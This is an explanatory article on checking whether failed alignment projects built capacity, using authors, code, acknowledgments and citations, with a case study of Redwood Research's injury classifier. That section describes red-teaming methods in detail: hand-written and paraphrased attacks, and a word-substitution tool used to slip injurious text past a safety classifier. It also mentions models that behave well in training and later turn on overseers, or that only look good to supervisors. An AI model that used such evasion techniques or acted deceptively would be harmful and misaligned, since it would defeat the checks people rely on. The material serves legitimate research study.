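# Checking whether failed alignment projects built capacity: tracing authors, code, acknowledgments and citations

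## What it means to say that a failed project built capacity

AI alignment research is the study of how to get AI systems to do what their developers and users intend, even when the systems know more than the people checking their work. Much of it is experimental: a team picks a property, tries to train a model to have it, and measures how close the model came. Several well-known projects of this kind fell far short of their goals.

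Defenders of failed projects often say the projects were worth running anyway because they trained researchers, produced software or datasets, or prepared later work. A capacity-building claim is the claim that a project left behind people, skills, tools or data that made later research better than it would have been. This is plausible for almost any project that employed able people for a year or two, so somebody has to check the claim before it can be used to tell fruitful failures from wasted ones.

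Redwood Research's injury classifier project is a clear example. Starting in August 2021, the team at this lab in Berkeley, California, tried to stop a language model that continues pieces of fiction from ever describing an injury. In September 2022, Daniel Ziegler, posting as dmz (2022), reported in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that the team had fallen well short. He credited the project with "value as a learning experience" but judged that it had produced much less progress on alignment than the team had hoped. The gains he listed included a better idea of how to run such a project and of what it might take for adversarial training (training a model on inputs that people devised to make it fail) to succeed. Ziegler was well placed to know what his colleagues had learned, but it was too early to tell whether that learning would improve anyone's later research.

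### Missed goals, null results and abandoned programmes

"Unsuccessful" can mean that a team missed its technical goal, that an experiment gave a null result, or that an organisation abandoned a programme.

A technical goal is the result that a team said in advance it was trying to achieve. Buck Shlegeris (2021), then Redwood's chief technology officer, described the lab's goal in *Redwood Research's current project* while the work was under way. The system should never continue a story with an injury, and human judges should prefer its filtered completions to unfiltered ones at least about half the time, so that safety did not reduce quality much. Shlegeris said he was not sure how literally to take "never". Stated goals can be imprecise like this, and a team can redefine them afterwards without quite noticing, so a statement dated before the results is much better evidence of the goal than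 one written after them.

A null result comes from an experiment that ran as designed and found no detectable difference between the conditions it compared. For example, one group might answer hard questions with an AI assistant and another without, and the two might score about the same. An abandoned programme is one its organisation stopped, perhaps before it produced any result. Redwood's project missed its goal, and the lab then dropped the injury task. Ziegler wrote in the comments under his post that the team expected to learn faster in simpler settings, and that the fixes it had in mind would have meant starting almost from scratch.

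A failed project can show that a method does not work only if the team applied the method well and used a measurement sensitive enough to detect success. Redwood could not rule out that it had applied its method badly. Ziegler wrote that the team had not demonstrated a negative result, since poor training choices could explain what it saw. He took the outcome as evidence that nobody should expect to achieve robustness easily "while making lots of mistakes", and as weak evidence about what a better-executed attempt on a more tractable task would find.

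Redwood Research's staff had made some of these distinctions before they had results. In a public question-and-answer thread in October 2021, Redwood listed ways it might turn out to have been useless: it might execute its research badly, execute it well and still fail, or succeed at things that did not matter. The staff member answering was unsure whether to call the second case a failure, because null results can help, and thought it looked most like one if the team could have known beforehand why the research would fail.

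An informative negative result is a research finding, and other teams can use it to avoid the dead end without hiring anyone from the project or using its code. A claim that the project built capacity is about what else it left behind. When a project produced no informative negative result, as at Redwood, the case for its value has to rest mostly on that claim.

### What capacity consists of, and what leaves a record

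Capacity here means people, skills, tools, data and organisations. They differ a great deal in how much an outsider can see.

People are the most visible form of capacity. Papers list authors, labs publish staff pages, and acknowledgments can name people missing from both. Shlegeris thanked twenty people by name, including engineers, four of the labellers who read and rated story completions, and outside advisers, and then apologised to anyone he had overlooked. Tools and data leave good records if the team released them, because later users copy the code or cite the dataset, but almost none if the team kept them in-house. Grants, job advertisements and publications can show that a lab survived and grew, but it is much harder to tell from them whether the lab became better at research.

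Skills leave hardly any direct record. A reader can establish that someone worked on a project in 2021 and ran a similar one in 2024, but can only infer that she learned the skills for the second project from the first. Phrases like "learning experience" mostly refer to skill, so the part of a capacity-building claim that matters most to the people making it is often the least documented.

In the October 2021 thread, Redwood Research said that part of its value lay in building the ability to do good research later, including for other organisations that might hire its employees away. This version of the claim is easier to check because anyone can look up where those employees went.

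### Four steps from a link to a gain

A capacity-building claim holds only if all of the following are true:

1. A connection exists. There is a trace, meaning a documented link between the project and later work, such as a shared author, reused code, an acknowledgment or a citation.
2. The later work used something from the project, whether or not it needed it.
3. The later work depended on what it used. Without it, the work would have been materially harder to do.
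4. The gain exceeds what the same people and money would have produced elsewhere. What would have happened had nobody run the project, and had its people and money gone to other things, is the counterfactual.

Ruth, an invented researcher, spends eighteen months on a twelve-person project to make language models report their own mistakes. The method never works, and the lab closes the project. Two years later, at a university, she is first author of an important paper on catching models that withhold information.

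Ruth's name is on both papers, so the connection takes five minutes to establish. So far, this shows only that she worked on both projects. Next, someone reads the code behind the new paper and finds that Ruth's group used an interface built by the old project to collect its human ratings.

Dependence is harder to show than use. If several free rating tools would have worked as well, or a student could have written a new one in two weeks, then Ruth used the interface but did not depend on it. Dependence starts to look likely if the old team had spent a year discovering which instructions make raters agree with each other, and her experiment failed under every other set of instructions. For evaluations of single cases, the World Bank's *Process Tracing Method in Program Evaluation* asks, at each key stage between a programme and its supposed effect, for evidence that alternative explanations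 cannot account for. A dated log of failed pilots with other instructions would meet that standard for Ruth. A warm acknowledgment would not, because people also thank colleagues for help they could have done without.

Even if that dependence is real, Ruth would have done something else with those eighteen months. She might have joined another lab, learned to run rating experiments on a project that also worked, and written her important paper a year sooner. Or she might have left for a job in finance and never written it. The net gain is the value of what happened minus the value of what would have happened instead, so it can be negative even if every link in the chain is real. It is also usually smaller than it looks. If someone else would have published the same result twelve months later, the project's contribution is only having the result twelve months early. The calculation also has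 to include the other eleven members of the team, because the project used their time as well.

Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so a checker has to estimate it, preferably from a comparison group of similar people or projects without the feature under study. TASO's *Process tracing briefing*, guidance from a British body that evaluates programmes in higher education, calls counterfactuals vital and passes on the advice to identify them before collecting data. It adds that some other outcome must have been possible. If Ruth would have written that paper whatever she did in the preceding years, a careful history of those years won't explain why she wrote it.

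Public records usually show whether later work is connected to a failed project, and often whether it used something the project produced. They seldom show whether the later work depended on it. They can also miss influence entirely. A conversation over lunch may change the design of an experiment and leave no trace, so a blank record is weak evidence that a project helped no one.

### Tracing forward and backward

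Research evaluators call following such links "historical tracing". In *Tracing from applied research programs to downstream innovations*, Ruegg and Thomas (2011) describe it as following related events over time to see whether and how research led to later developments. They drew on five such studies for the US Department of Energy and argued for combining several techniques within one study. Slides by Rosalie Ruegg for TIA Consulting list interviews, document review, citation analysis and the study of relationships between institutions.

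Forward tracing means starting with everyone and everything in a project and recording what became of each, including those that led nowhere. Backward tracing means starting with a later success and looking for its origins. In Ruth's case, a backward trace starts with her important paper and leads to the failed project on her CV. A forward trace starts with all twelve staff, the interface and whatever data the team collected, and it might lead to Ruth's paper, three people who left research, and a dataset that nobody downloaded.

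Evaluators tend to choose whether to trace forward or backward according to the question they are asking. *Looking both ways*, a 2018 review of how evaluators study the influence of research on public policy, counted 61 assessments of what a body of research achieved that traced forward and only seven that traced backward. Among assessments of how policymakers use research, 63 traced backward. A claim that a project built capacity is about what the project yielded, so it calls for a forward trace. Stories about fruitful failures tend to run backward, from a successful person to the project in her past, and a collection of such stories carries survivorship bias, the error of examining only the people or projects that remained visible.

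Backward tracing is still useful because it can turn up a source that nobody thought to follow, and it shows how many other things a success also drew on. One team, writing for AEA365, a blog of the American Evaluation Association, ran both forward and backward traces on the same medical intervention to study the US National Institutes of Health's contribution. Attribution is difficult in either direction. Rogers and Jordan (2011), in *Introduction to a special section on approaches to predicting and tracing R&D*, warn that the effects of new knowledge are notoriously hard to predict and, once they appear, very hard to trace back to particular research.

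### The case made in advance

Most claims that a project built capacity are made after it has failed. An argument made before the results is more useful, because nobody could have fitted it to the outcome. The most complete one for this kind of alignment work is Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), which she wrote in a personal capacity while working at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

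Cotra wanted researchers to practise on models that already had the potential to outperform some group of people at some task. Her example was GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which had learned a great deal about illness but tended to answer health questions as a random internet user would. She proposed finding ways to get the best advice such a model could give, even when the people training it knew less than it had learned.

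She expected practical know-how and infrastructure to be one of the benefits. She reasoned that successful alignment would probably involve learning from human judgments, so small details would matter: which judges to pick, how to train them, how to word the questions, how to combine answers and catch bad ones, and whether researchers had an easy platform for gathering feedback. Work on current models could build up "tools, infrastructure, best practices, and tricks of the trade", which would be useful even if the work failed at something harder. She answered the objection that such work would not deal with a model that behaves well in training and later turns on its overseers, which she considered the scariest single source of risk. She conceded that her projects might not solve that problem, but held that the know-how would still matter.

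Cotra also expected the work to develop people's skills and careers. She guessed that a strong software engineer could retrain in machine learning in six to twelve months and start contributing, and that impressive results would help the careers of researchers who worry about catastrophic risk from AI. She would not have supported the work for the career benefits alone, but thought they could decide a close case.

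She was careful about the counterfactual, which is rare in this kind of writing. She expected that most of the know-how would "eventually be developed anyway", so she claimed only that the work made it come sooner and better, which would matter most if powerful AI came soon. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, had led a 2020 paper on training models to summarise text from human feedback. She thought it reasonably likely that if he had not, no paper of similar scale and quality would have appeared for another year or so. She offered no comparison to support this guess, but the delay is the right quantity to estimate.

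A commenter under *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* feared that training on human feedback would produce systems that look good to their supervisors without being good. If so, some of the skill a team gained would be at the wrong thing, and the team could become very practised without helping later research much. Cotra agreed that this was a danger to watch for. She also acknowledged that the hardest of her proposed problems, helping non-experts supervise a model as well as experts could, might need new concepts first. But she added that working on the problem could prompt those concepts.

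### Why funders and researchers care

Whether failed projects build capacity affects which projects are worth funding. If they reliably leave useful people and tools behind, an ambitious project with a one-in-ten chance of success is worth more than those odds suggest, and it makes sense to pay extra for releasing code and data. If they don't, a funder who believes they do will pay for the failed project and then for a follow-on project whose main credential is experience from the first. Researchers face a similar choice on a smaller scale when they decide whether to join a long-shot project, or whether to spend a month documenting software for an experiment that did not work.

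The field was also small enough that it mattered what else a project's staff could have worked on. In the October 2021 thread, Redwood Research estimated that about 100 people, to an order of magnitude, were doing alignment research out of concern about existential risk. Redwood then had ten staff, so by those figures one lab's bet occupied roughly a tenth of the field, or less without operations staff. Redwood also guessed that another 30 to 100 people would start such work if the right institutions existed. A project that hired from this second group took little from other alignment research, so even modest results could be a gain, whereas one that hired from neighbouring alignment teams had to achieve more than those teams would have with the same people.

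## How to read author lists, code, acknowledgments and citations

Four kinds of public record are useful for tracing a failed project: lists of people, released code and data, acknowledgments, and citations. Each can be wrong in its own way, by suggesting use where there was none (a false positive) or omitting real use (a false negative).

The checker starts by listing every person, repository, dataset and write-up the project had, with dates, and finalizes the list before looking at any later work. A checker who then adds people because their names appear in later papers is tracing backward again, and will end up with a list of the ones who did well.

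### People

Author lists are the easiest place to start, but they are incomplete. Suppose the paper from Ruth's twelve-person project names seven authors. To find the other five and follow all twelve, a checker would:

1. Read the byline and any statement of contributions on everything the project published, blog posts included.
2. Look up the lab's staff page as it stood at the time. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine keeps dated copies of many web pages, and copies from before, during and after the project show roughly who joined and who left.
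3. Add names from the acknowledgments and from the commit history, which is the log of who changed the project's code and when.
4. Find out where each person went next, from personal sites, later employers' staff pages and career sites such as LinkedIn.
5. Write down what each person had already done before joining.

The last step is tedious, but it guards against the most common false positive. If Ruth had already run two rating studies for her doctorate, her skill at them is no evidence that the project taught her anything. Her later career would look the same either way, so you can't tell the difference from a trace that begins on the project's first day.

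Databases build author profiles partly by machine, so they can merge two researchers called Wei Zhang into one profile, or split a researcher's papers between two profiles after she changes her name. A name should count as a match only if other evidence supports it, such as an employer that fits the dates, a shared coauthor, or an ORCID (a number that identifies one researcher across publications).

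The usual false negative is someone who never appears as an author, as is often the case for engineers, contractors and data labellers. People who move to companies may also stop publishing altogether. If the publication record of one of Ruth's colleagues stops in 2022, he may have left research, or he may be doing his best work at a lab that publishes nothing.

Even a correctly matched author is a poor sign that the later work used the earlier work, because people cite their own papers for many reasons. In *Identifying Meaningful Citations*, Valenzuela, Ha and Etzioni (2015) had an expert mark which of 465 citations between papers on language processing reflected real use. They then tested how well single clues identified those citations, tuning each clue to catch 90% of them. At that setting, about 22% of the citations flagged by a shared author were real uses, compared with about 15% of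 citations picked at random.

### Code and data

Released code gives firmer evidence, because a checker can open the later program and see what is in it. The best sign is an import, a line that loads the project's software into someone else's. Files that list the packages a program needs show the same thing and are easier to search. Licence notices can reveal pasted code that contains no import. The MIT licence, for instance, lets anyone copy code on condition that they keep the copyright notice, so a checker can search for the project's exact notice. For data, the checker can read the dataset card, the page that describes a dataset on the hosting site Hugging Face, since cards for derived datasets often name the original. In each case the checker should confirm that the borrowed piece helped produce the published results, because programs often contain imports they no longer use.

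Forks and downloads are much easier to count than actual use, but neither shows that anyone used the code. A fork is a copy of a repository under another account, and users of the code-hosting site GitHub can make one by clicking a button. People fork a repository to bookmark it, propose a one-line correction or complete a course assignment. A fork that nobody has changed since it was copied shows only brief interest. Download counts can include automated tests and the same machine fetching the same file every night.

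Downloads also go overwhelmingly to documented datasets. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024) covered the 24,065 datasets on Hugging Face in March 2023. Only 30.9% had a dataset card with anything written on it, and those accounted for 95.0% of download traffic. Documentation may attract users, or people may document the datasets they expect to be popular. If documentation does attract users, low downloads for a failed project's undocumented data partly reflect the missing card.

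A better measure of reuse is the number of papers that use a dataset, though it is noisy too. The largest relevant study, *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021), used Papers with Code, a website that linked machine learning papers to their code, datasets and benchmark results. Contributors added datasets and tasks by hand, and the site then searched for further uses by keyword. In June 2021 the team found 4,384 datasets there and collected 60,647 papers that the site associated with them. They noticed that the site would log a use merely because a paper named a dataset several times. To reduce this error, they discarded every supposed use in which the paper and dataset had no task in common.

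The team compared 133 research communities, each built around a task such as generating images. In more than half of them, at least 57.8% of dataset use involved data made for a different task. The figure was 71.9% in computer vision, but half of the language-processing communities used data from other tasks less than 27.4% of the time. Someone who looks for reuse only in papers on a project's own topic will therefore miss some of it, though probably less for text than for images.

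Reuse was also very unequal. Koch and colleagues measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if papers use all datasets equally and 1 if they all use the same one. By 2020 the median task had a coefficient of 0.60. If each dataset is credited to its last author's institution, datasets from twelve institutions accounted for over half of the 43,140 uses across the whole site. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) found a similar pattern in the same source, where as many papers used the top 10% of language datasets as used all the others together.

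So modest reuse is normal, and heavy reuse may partly reflect the lab's fame. A failed project's dataset should be compared with a typical dataset of the same age. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* provides only part of that comparison, because its sample left out datasets that nobody else had ever used, and a forward trace has to include those.

Stricter rules for counting reuse produce fewer false matches but miss more real cases. *DataFinder* (2023), which built a system for recommending datasets, looked for dataset names under headings such as "experiment" and "results" to avoid passing mentions in related-work sections. This made the automatic labels more precise but incomplete. They usually tied a research question to a single dataset, while the median question in the expert-annotated test set had three relevant ones.

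A different error is to count every citation of the paper that introduced a dataset as a use of the dataset. *LAND* (2026), a survey of datasets for brain-inspired computing, points out that some of these papers have a main contribution other than the data, and that later work may cite them for that contribution.

People can also reuse work under another name. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) describes a dataset that went offline in June 2019 after reporting in the *Financial Times*, but people could still download it and its derivatives and were using them in scientific papers. A search for the original name alone would have missed some of that use. The same paper mentions the Pima Indians Diabetes Dataset, which researchers have used thousands of times as a toy exercise in classification. Despite this heavy use, they probably don't depend on it much, since another small table of numbers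 would do for most toy exercises.

Meta shut Papers with Code without notice on 24–25 July 2025, according to CodeSOTA's *Papers with Code* (2026), and the site's address soon redirected to a page of trending papers on Hugging Face. CodeSOTA counts 9,327 leaderboards and 79,817 links between papers and code on the old site, but it offers itself as a replacement and so has an interest in making the loss look large. Much of the data survives in archives that take no new entries. Coursera's *papers with code* describes a public archive on GitHub, last updated in September 2025, and a copy on Hugging Face that covers papers, code links and evaluation tables.

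Individual records may still be hard to find. In the Hugging Face forum thread *Missing dataset after PapersWithCode migration*, Arnaud asked what had happened to a dataset's entry and could find no official explanation. Niels, from Hugging Face's open-source team, has been rebuilding the service with AI agents that read papers. He wrote on Hacker News that he had so far covered only high-impact papers, which are unlikely to include a failed project's dataset. A checker can use the archive to find reuse up to mid-2025 but has to search by hand for anything later.

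### Acknowledgments

Acknowledgments appear at the end of a paper, in a footnote on its first page or at the bottom of a blog post, so a search of titles and abstracts won't reach them. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how much such a search can miss. Web of Science returned 11 results for "Spanish plume", the name of a weather pattern, because it covers only titles, abstracts and keywords. Google Scholar, which searches full text, returned 183. Finding acknowledgments takes a full-text search for each person on the inventory, the project's name and the names of its tools. The exact words should be copied into the spreadsheet, so that it's clear later what each person was thanked for.

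Some acknowledgments are specific enough to sort by type of help. In *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets*, Ciston (2023) thanks ten colleagues for conversations and feedback on drafts, two people for administrative support, one for technical perspective and contributions, and others for proofreading, design and project management. Ciston also thanks members of a university library project for inspiration and "a warm and enriching research environment". Any of these could be cited as evidence that a project built capacity, but some are much stronger evidence than others. The technical contribution is the most worth following up, because it might have become part of the work itself. Feedback on a draft shows only that someone read it. A good research environment may matter more than all the other help, but outsiders can't check it.

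Many acknowledgments give much less detail. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* thanks the reviewers as a group and lists research grants and a fellowship. Funding credits can establish that the same money supported two projects, but not that anything learned in the first reached the second. If a friend had shared code with the team or talked them out of a bad design, this acknowledgment would not show it, and such omissions are the usual cause of false negatives.

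Most false positives in acknowledgments come from courtesy. Authors thank senior people for short conversations, and they thank people for help unrelated to the project under study. If a 2025 paper thanks Ruth for comments, she may have drawn on something she learned in 2024. Thanks for code or data are more useful because the checker can look for the code or data in the later paper's repository. When the wording is vague, asking the author is often quickest, as long as the coding sheet marks the answer as a recollection and not a document.

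### Citations

Citations serve different purposes. A later paper might mention Ruth's project as one of several attempts to make models report their own mistakes (background), report that a new method beat the project's method (comparison), argue that the project's raters disagreed too often for its results to mean much (criticism), or collect its ratings with the project's interface (use). Criticism is hard to interpret because it can show that other people learned from the failure without showing that the project left any skills or tools behind.

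Most citations do not reflect use. Valenzuela and colleagues drew 465 citations from a collection of 20,527 language-processing papers with 106,509 citations among them. An expert labelled each one as related work, comparison, using the work or extending it, and only 14.6% used or extended the cited work. A second expert labelled part of the sample and agreed with the first on 83.6% of the citations when using all four labels, and on 93.9% when labelling them only as important or incidental.

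Other evidence supports this. Lemire (2013) reports on a project that asked volunteers which references in their own papers had been really influential. The 100 papers averaged 30 references each, and volunteers picked about three per paper. In the collection of meteorology articles that Al Kalbani and colleagues worked from, 18 of the 102 articles containing the phrase "Spanish plume" discussed the subject in substance, and the rest mentioned it in passing. These studies measure different things in different fields, and none of them covers alignment research. But their results all fall between a tenth and a fifth, which is a sensible starting guess for the share of a project's citations that are meaningful.

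The checker should search more than one database for citations, since each misses some. For every citing paper, the checker should open the full text, find every mention of the project (including informal ones that use a nickname or an author's surname), note the section, and copy the sentence. It also helps to record separately what the citation is for and how central it is to the paper, as Jurgens, Kumar and colleagues (2016) did for nearly 2,000 citations in language-processing papers. The section is a useful clue but can't replace reading. In *Identifying Meaningful Citations*, the best single clue was the number of citations in each section of the later paper, but at the setting that caught 90% of the important citations, only 37% of the citations it picked out were important.

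Valenzuela and colleagues combined all their clues in a program that reached 65% precision at 90% recall, meaning that 65% of the citations it flagged reflected use, and it flagged 90% of all the citations that did. If a failed project has 200 citations and 14.6% of them (about 29) reflect use, a program this accurate would flag about 40, of which about 26 would be correct. A person can check those 40 papers in a few days, and the unchecked count should not be reported as a result.

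### Sorting citations with language models

Language models have become the obvious tool for classifying why a paper is cited, but their error rates depend heavily on the task. In *Can LLMs Predict Citation Intent?*, Koloveas, Chatzopoulos and colleagues (2025) tested twelve open models of up to 27 billion parameters, prompting them with instructions and, in most set-ups, examples. The best F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 78 out of 100 with three categories (background, method, comparison of results) and about 65 with six categories on a different set of citations. Those models are old by now, but the results are still a reason to use few categories.

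The citation categories also have to fit the question. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025), which studied how scientists adopt AI models, sorted citations into background, uses and extends, which is close to what a trace needs. It tried existing classifiers such as MultiCite, with mixed success, and then used language models. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) used a model to sort citations into supporting, contrasting and mentioning. Its "supporting" category includes any cited work whose findings fit the later paper's claims, even if the later paper took nothing from that work. Counts from different schemes are therefore not interchangeable.

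A program in *MUSES* (2026) tried to separate "generative" citations, roughly those where the earlier work shaped the new one, from the rest. Its precision was 63% and its recall 93%, close to the 2015 figures, although the task and data were different. Its precision in ordinary use is probably lower, because the researchers deliberately added extra generative citations to the sample, which raises precision, and used the same data to choose their model.

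Newer and much larger models can still misclassify a passing mention as a substantial discussion. Al Kalbani and colleagues had three current tools each build a database of all 102 weather articles that included the role "Spanish plume" played in each one. All three correctly identified the 18 substantial articles. But Claude Code running Claude Opus 5 also labelled 40% of the passing mentions as substantial, Google's NotebookLM 77%, and OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol 79%. Codex's labels would give 84 substantial articles, compared with 18 in the published review. The comparison takes that review's judgments as correct and covers only one topic in one field, but an error in this direction would make almost any failed project look influential.

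The same tools were much better at finding the passages to judge. All of the quotations from Codex and Claude Code matched the source articles word for word, but NotebookLM altered 7 of its 101. So it is reasonable to have a tool extract each mention with its page number, check the quotations with a script, and leave the decision about use to a person.

Finding the papers also takes care, because a search without library access can miss many of them. Codex located 42 of the 102 articles when searching only the open web, and 82 once the team had logged in through a university library. Claude Code's count rose from 15 to 79.

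### Why citation databases undercount alignment research

Much alignment research first appears as posts on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two websites where researchers publish and comment on each other's work. Ziegler's account of the injury classifier and Cotra's case for practising on current models were both posts. Citation databases work mainly from papers with reference lists, while posts tend to cite earlier work through links in the text. A database may therefore have no record of a post to attach citations to, and it may not count the post's own links as citations. When a paper cites a post, it may give the web address in a footnote, which reference-matching software can easily miss. Some work appears as a forum post, a page on the lab's site and a later preprint, which splits its citations among the three.

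Suppose Ruth's old project described its instructions for raters only in a forum post, and four later posts and one preprint used them. A database that covers preprints but not posts would show at most one citation, and none if the preprint put the link in a footnote.

This affects failed projects more than successful ones, because a team whose method didn't work has less reason to turn its write-up into a paper. It also makes citation counts an unfair way to compare a lab that publishes papers with one that writes posts. The remedy is to search the forums for each write-up's title and web address, and to check the list of later posts that LessWrong displays under many pages. Links found this way need the same sorting as citations, because forum writers link freely and many of these links will be background too.

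### A coding sheet

The simplest way to record the evidence fairly is to give each possible connection one row and fill in the same five columns. Here is part of a sheet for Ruth's project, with invented entries.

| Item | Date | Type of record | What was taken | Evidence of dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 2024 | People: author of both papers | Perhaps skill at running rating studies | Unknown |
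| Rating interface | 2024 | Code: import in the later paper's repository | The interface | Weak: free tools would have worked |
| Instructions for raters | 2024 | Acknowledgment: thanks for sharing instructions | The instructions | Strong: dated log of failed pilots with other instructions |
| Project's paper | 2023 | Citation: related-work section of another lab's paper | Nothing | None |
| Project's dataset | 2022–2026 | Data: 40 downloads, no paper found | Unknown | Unknown |
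| Engineer missing from the byline | 2022 | People: archived staff page, nothing later | Unknown | Unknown |

The date is the date of the evidence, and each row should also keep a link to the document and the exact words relied on. "None" means the checker looked where dependence would show and did not find it. "Unknown" means the records aren't enough to tell. Without an "unknown" option, people guess, and someone who already likes the project will guess that there was dependence.

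Researchers who label citations also need an "uncertain" option. *A Comparison of DeepSeek and Other LLMs* (2025) reports 20 citations that its human labellers marked "not sure". In *MUSES*, two people labelled the same 300 citations, with "uncertain" as one of three broad categories. Their agreement was 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Two people should likewise fill in at least part of a coding sheet separately, compare answers, and rewrite any category they keep disagreeing about.

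The final count should be a range that allows for the unknowns. In the sheet above, one of the six connections shows strong dependence and three are unknown, so with complete records the count would be between one and four.

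## Redwood Research's injury classifier, 2021–2022

Redwood's injury classifier is unusually easy to study for a failed project, because the team published a correction and its leaders later spoke frankly about what became of the work. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) first reported it as a qualified success. Ziegler's takeaways post followed in September, and the team revised the paper for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt went back over the whole history in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, released in January 2026 and recorded about five months earlier. Greenblatt, a researcher, began working with Redwood in December 2021, when the project was well under way.

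### How the filter worked

In Redwood's system, the language model GPT-Neo was given three sentences of fan fiction and wrote a fourth. A much smaller model, the classifier, then estimated the probability that the new sentence introduced an injury. If the estimate was above a threshold, the system discarded the sentence and generated another, giving up after 100 attempts.

Contractors labelled the training data using a written definition, which Ziegler and colleagues reproduce. An injury had to be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, and it could happen to a person or an animal. Illness and death counted, as did injuries that the sentence only implied. Implied injuries made the task harder. In one example, a character glares at his trouser leg as the cloth darkens from the inside, and the classifier had to detect that he was bleeding.

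The filter rejected any sentence that the classifier gave more than about a 0.2% chance of involving injury. To set this threshold, the team asked people to compare filtered and unfiltered sentences, then chose the lowest value at which they could be fairly confident that raters would still prefer the filtered one at least 48% of the time (50% would mean no loss of quality). At this threshold, the filter discarded more than half of the generator's output, including a good deal of harmless text.

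### Three rounds of attack and retraining

The team trained the first classifier, the baseline, on 166,210 labelled snippets, each with three sentences and a continuation. They then attacked it in three rounds. After each round, labellers checked the new snippets, and the team added them to the training data and trained a new classifier.

1. Contractors wrote snippets by hand, trying to describe an injury that the classifier would rate as less than 5% likely. This produced 1,492 training examples.
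2. GPT-3 paraphrased the handwritten snippets, and the team kept the paraphrases that also got past the classifier. This added 12,514.
3. Contractors rewrote violent snippets with the help of a special tool, which added 4,904.

The tool highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's estimate. When a contractor clicked on a word, it listed possible replacements, ordered by how much each would lower the estimate. Someone who clicked on "sword" might see "katana", "axe" and "scythe".

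For the final comparison, the team trained the baseline classifier and three others, each adding one round of attack data. The attack data replaced an equal number of ordinary snippets, so any improvement came from the kind of data and not the amount.

### What the team reported and then corrected

The most striking result in the first version was that filtering cut the share of continuations containing an injury from about 2.4% to 0.003%. That result came from the baseline classifier, before any adversarial training. Labellers had marked 2,447 of the 100,033 random snippets in the test set as injurious, and each of the four classifiers missed two or three of them. The final classifier's estimated failure rate was 0.002%, but there were too few misses to distinguish it from the baseline's rate. The strict threshold accounted for nearly all of the reduction. The abstract of the final version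 omits the 0.003% figure.

Adversarial training did make the classifier harder to attack. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, in the final version of *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, give the average time a contractor needed to find one snippet that fooled it:

| Classifier | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20 minutes | 13 minutes |
| After all three rounds | 44 minutes | 26 minutes |

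Training on the attacks roughly doubled the time contractors needed to fool the classifier. The goal had been a system that never failed, but a determined contractor could still beat this one within a few hours.

The table also corrects the claim by Ziegler and colleagues, in their first version, that the tool made attacking ten times as productive. They based this on a single contractor, who found a successful attack every 20 minutes with the tool and only one in three and a half hours without it. In the September post, Ziegler, writing as dmz, put the gain at about twofold. The times in the table imply slightly less, with attacks found 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast.

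Two quick checks after publication were more damaging. The team tested the classifier on tool-assisted rewrites kept out of training, using a threshold of 0.5, so that it flagged a rewrite only if it rated an injury as more likely than not. It called over 99% of them harmless, although labellers had marked about two-thirds as injurious. The working threshold was much stricter, so the filter could still catch some of the injurious ones, but a classifier that had learned what the rewrites had in common should have rated many of them as probable injuries.

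In the other check, Nate Thomas, Redwood's chief executive, used the tool to build a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies. The classifier gave the passage a 0.10% chance of containing an injury, low enough to pass. Thomas could write both the story and its continuation, and he took about 40 minutes to find the passage.

Ziegler's post also casts doubt on the doubling. He suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognise the style of the contractors' attacks and flag it more readily, without getting much better at detecting injuries in other text. If so, the doubling overstates how robust the classifier had become, because an attacker with a different style would have fooled it more easily.

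### Why the failure taught so little about the method

Ziegler's list of mistakes explains why the team could not claim a clear negative result either. The contractors were told to push the classifier's estimate as low as possible while keeping the snippet injurious, so they wrote borderline cases, and the classifier never trained on the flagrant ones it most needed to catch. The team also updated the classifier only once while collecting the tool-assisted attacks, so contractors could reuse a trick that worked. Frequent retraining would have forced them to find new ones.

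The choice of task caused a third problem, because a small model could fail just by not understanding the story. A bigger model would have done better, but that would have been little evidence about whether adversarial training can stop a capable system from doing something it knows how to do. In the comments, Quintin Pope showed that GPT-3 could classify the exploding-eyes passage correctly if prompted to go through it sentence by sentence. Thomas replied that this was unsurprising, since he had built the passage to fool Redwood's classifier, not GPT-3. The useful question was how quickly the same tools could break any given model. The exchange did not settle how much of the failure came from the method and how much from the size of the model.

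Anonymous critics of Redwood argued in 2023 that the failure should have surprised nobody. Hundreds or perhaps thousands of researchers had spent almost a decade trying to make image classifiers robust. On a standard test, the best classifiers still got fewer than half of the images right after an attacker made changes a person could barely see. Redwood had chosen a harder version of the problem, in which the attacker could write anything. The critics thought that more reading and some conversations with specialists would have saved considerable time and money.

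Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley who advised Redwood part-time, disagreed, saying that people can tell this kind of story about any ambitious project once it has failed, and that colleagues had advised him against many of his own most successful projects. He thought the mistake was taking on two hard problems at once, by defending against attackers who could write anything and using a definition of failure that only people could judge. Because Redwood cared mainly about the first problem, he thought it should have started with the simplest task that posed it. He said Redwood had moved in this direction after the paper. The critics then agreed that the problem had been worth choosing, but still thought the team should have prepared better.

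Steinhardt seems right about hindsight, but his own diagnosis weakens the case for counting the project's lessons as capacity. An experienced researcher could have advised the team in an afternoon to "start with the simplest version". Spending more than a year to learn this was worthwhile only if the team would have ignored the advice, or if the work taught them other things that nobody could have told them.

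### The twelve authors

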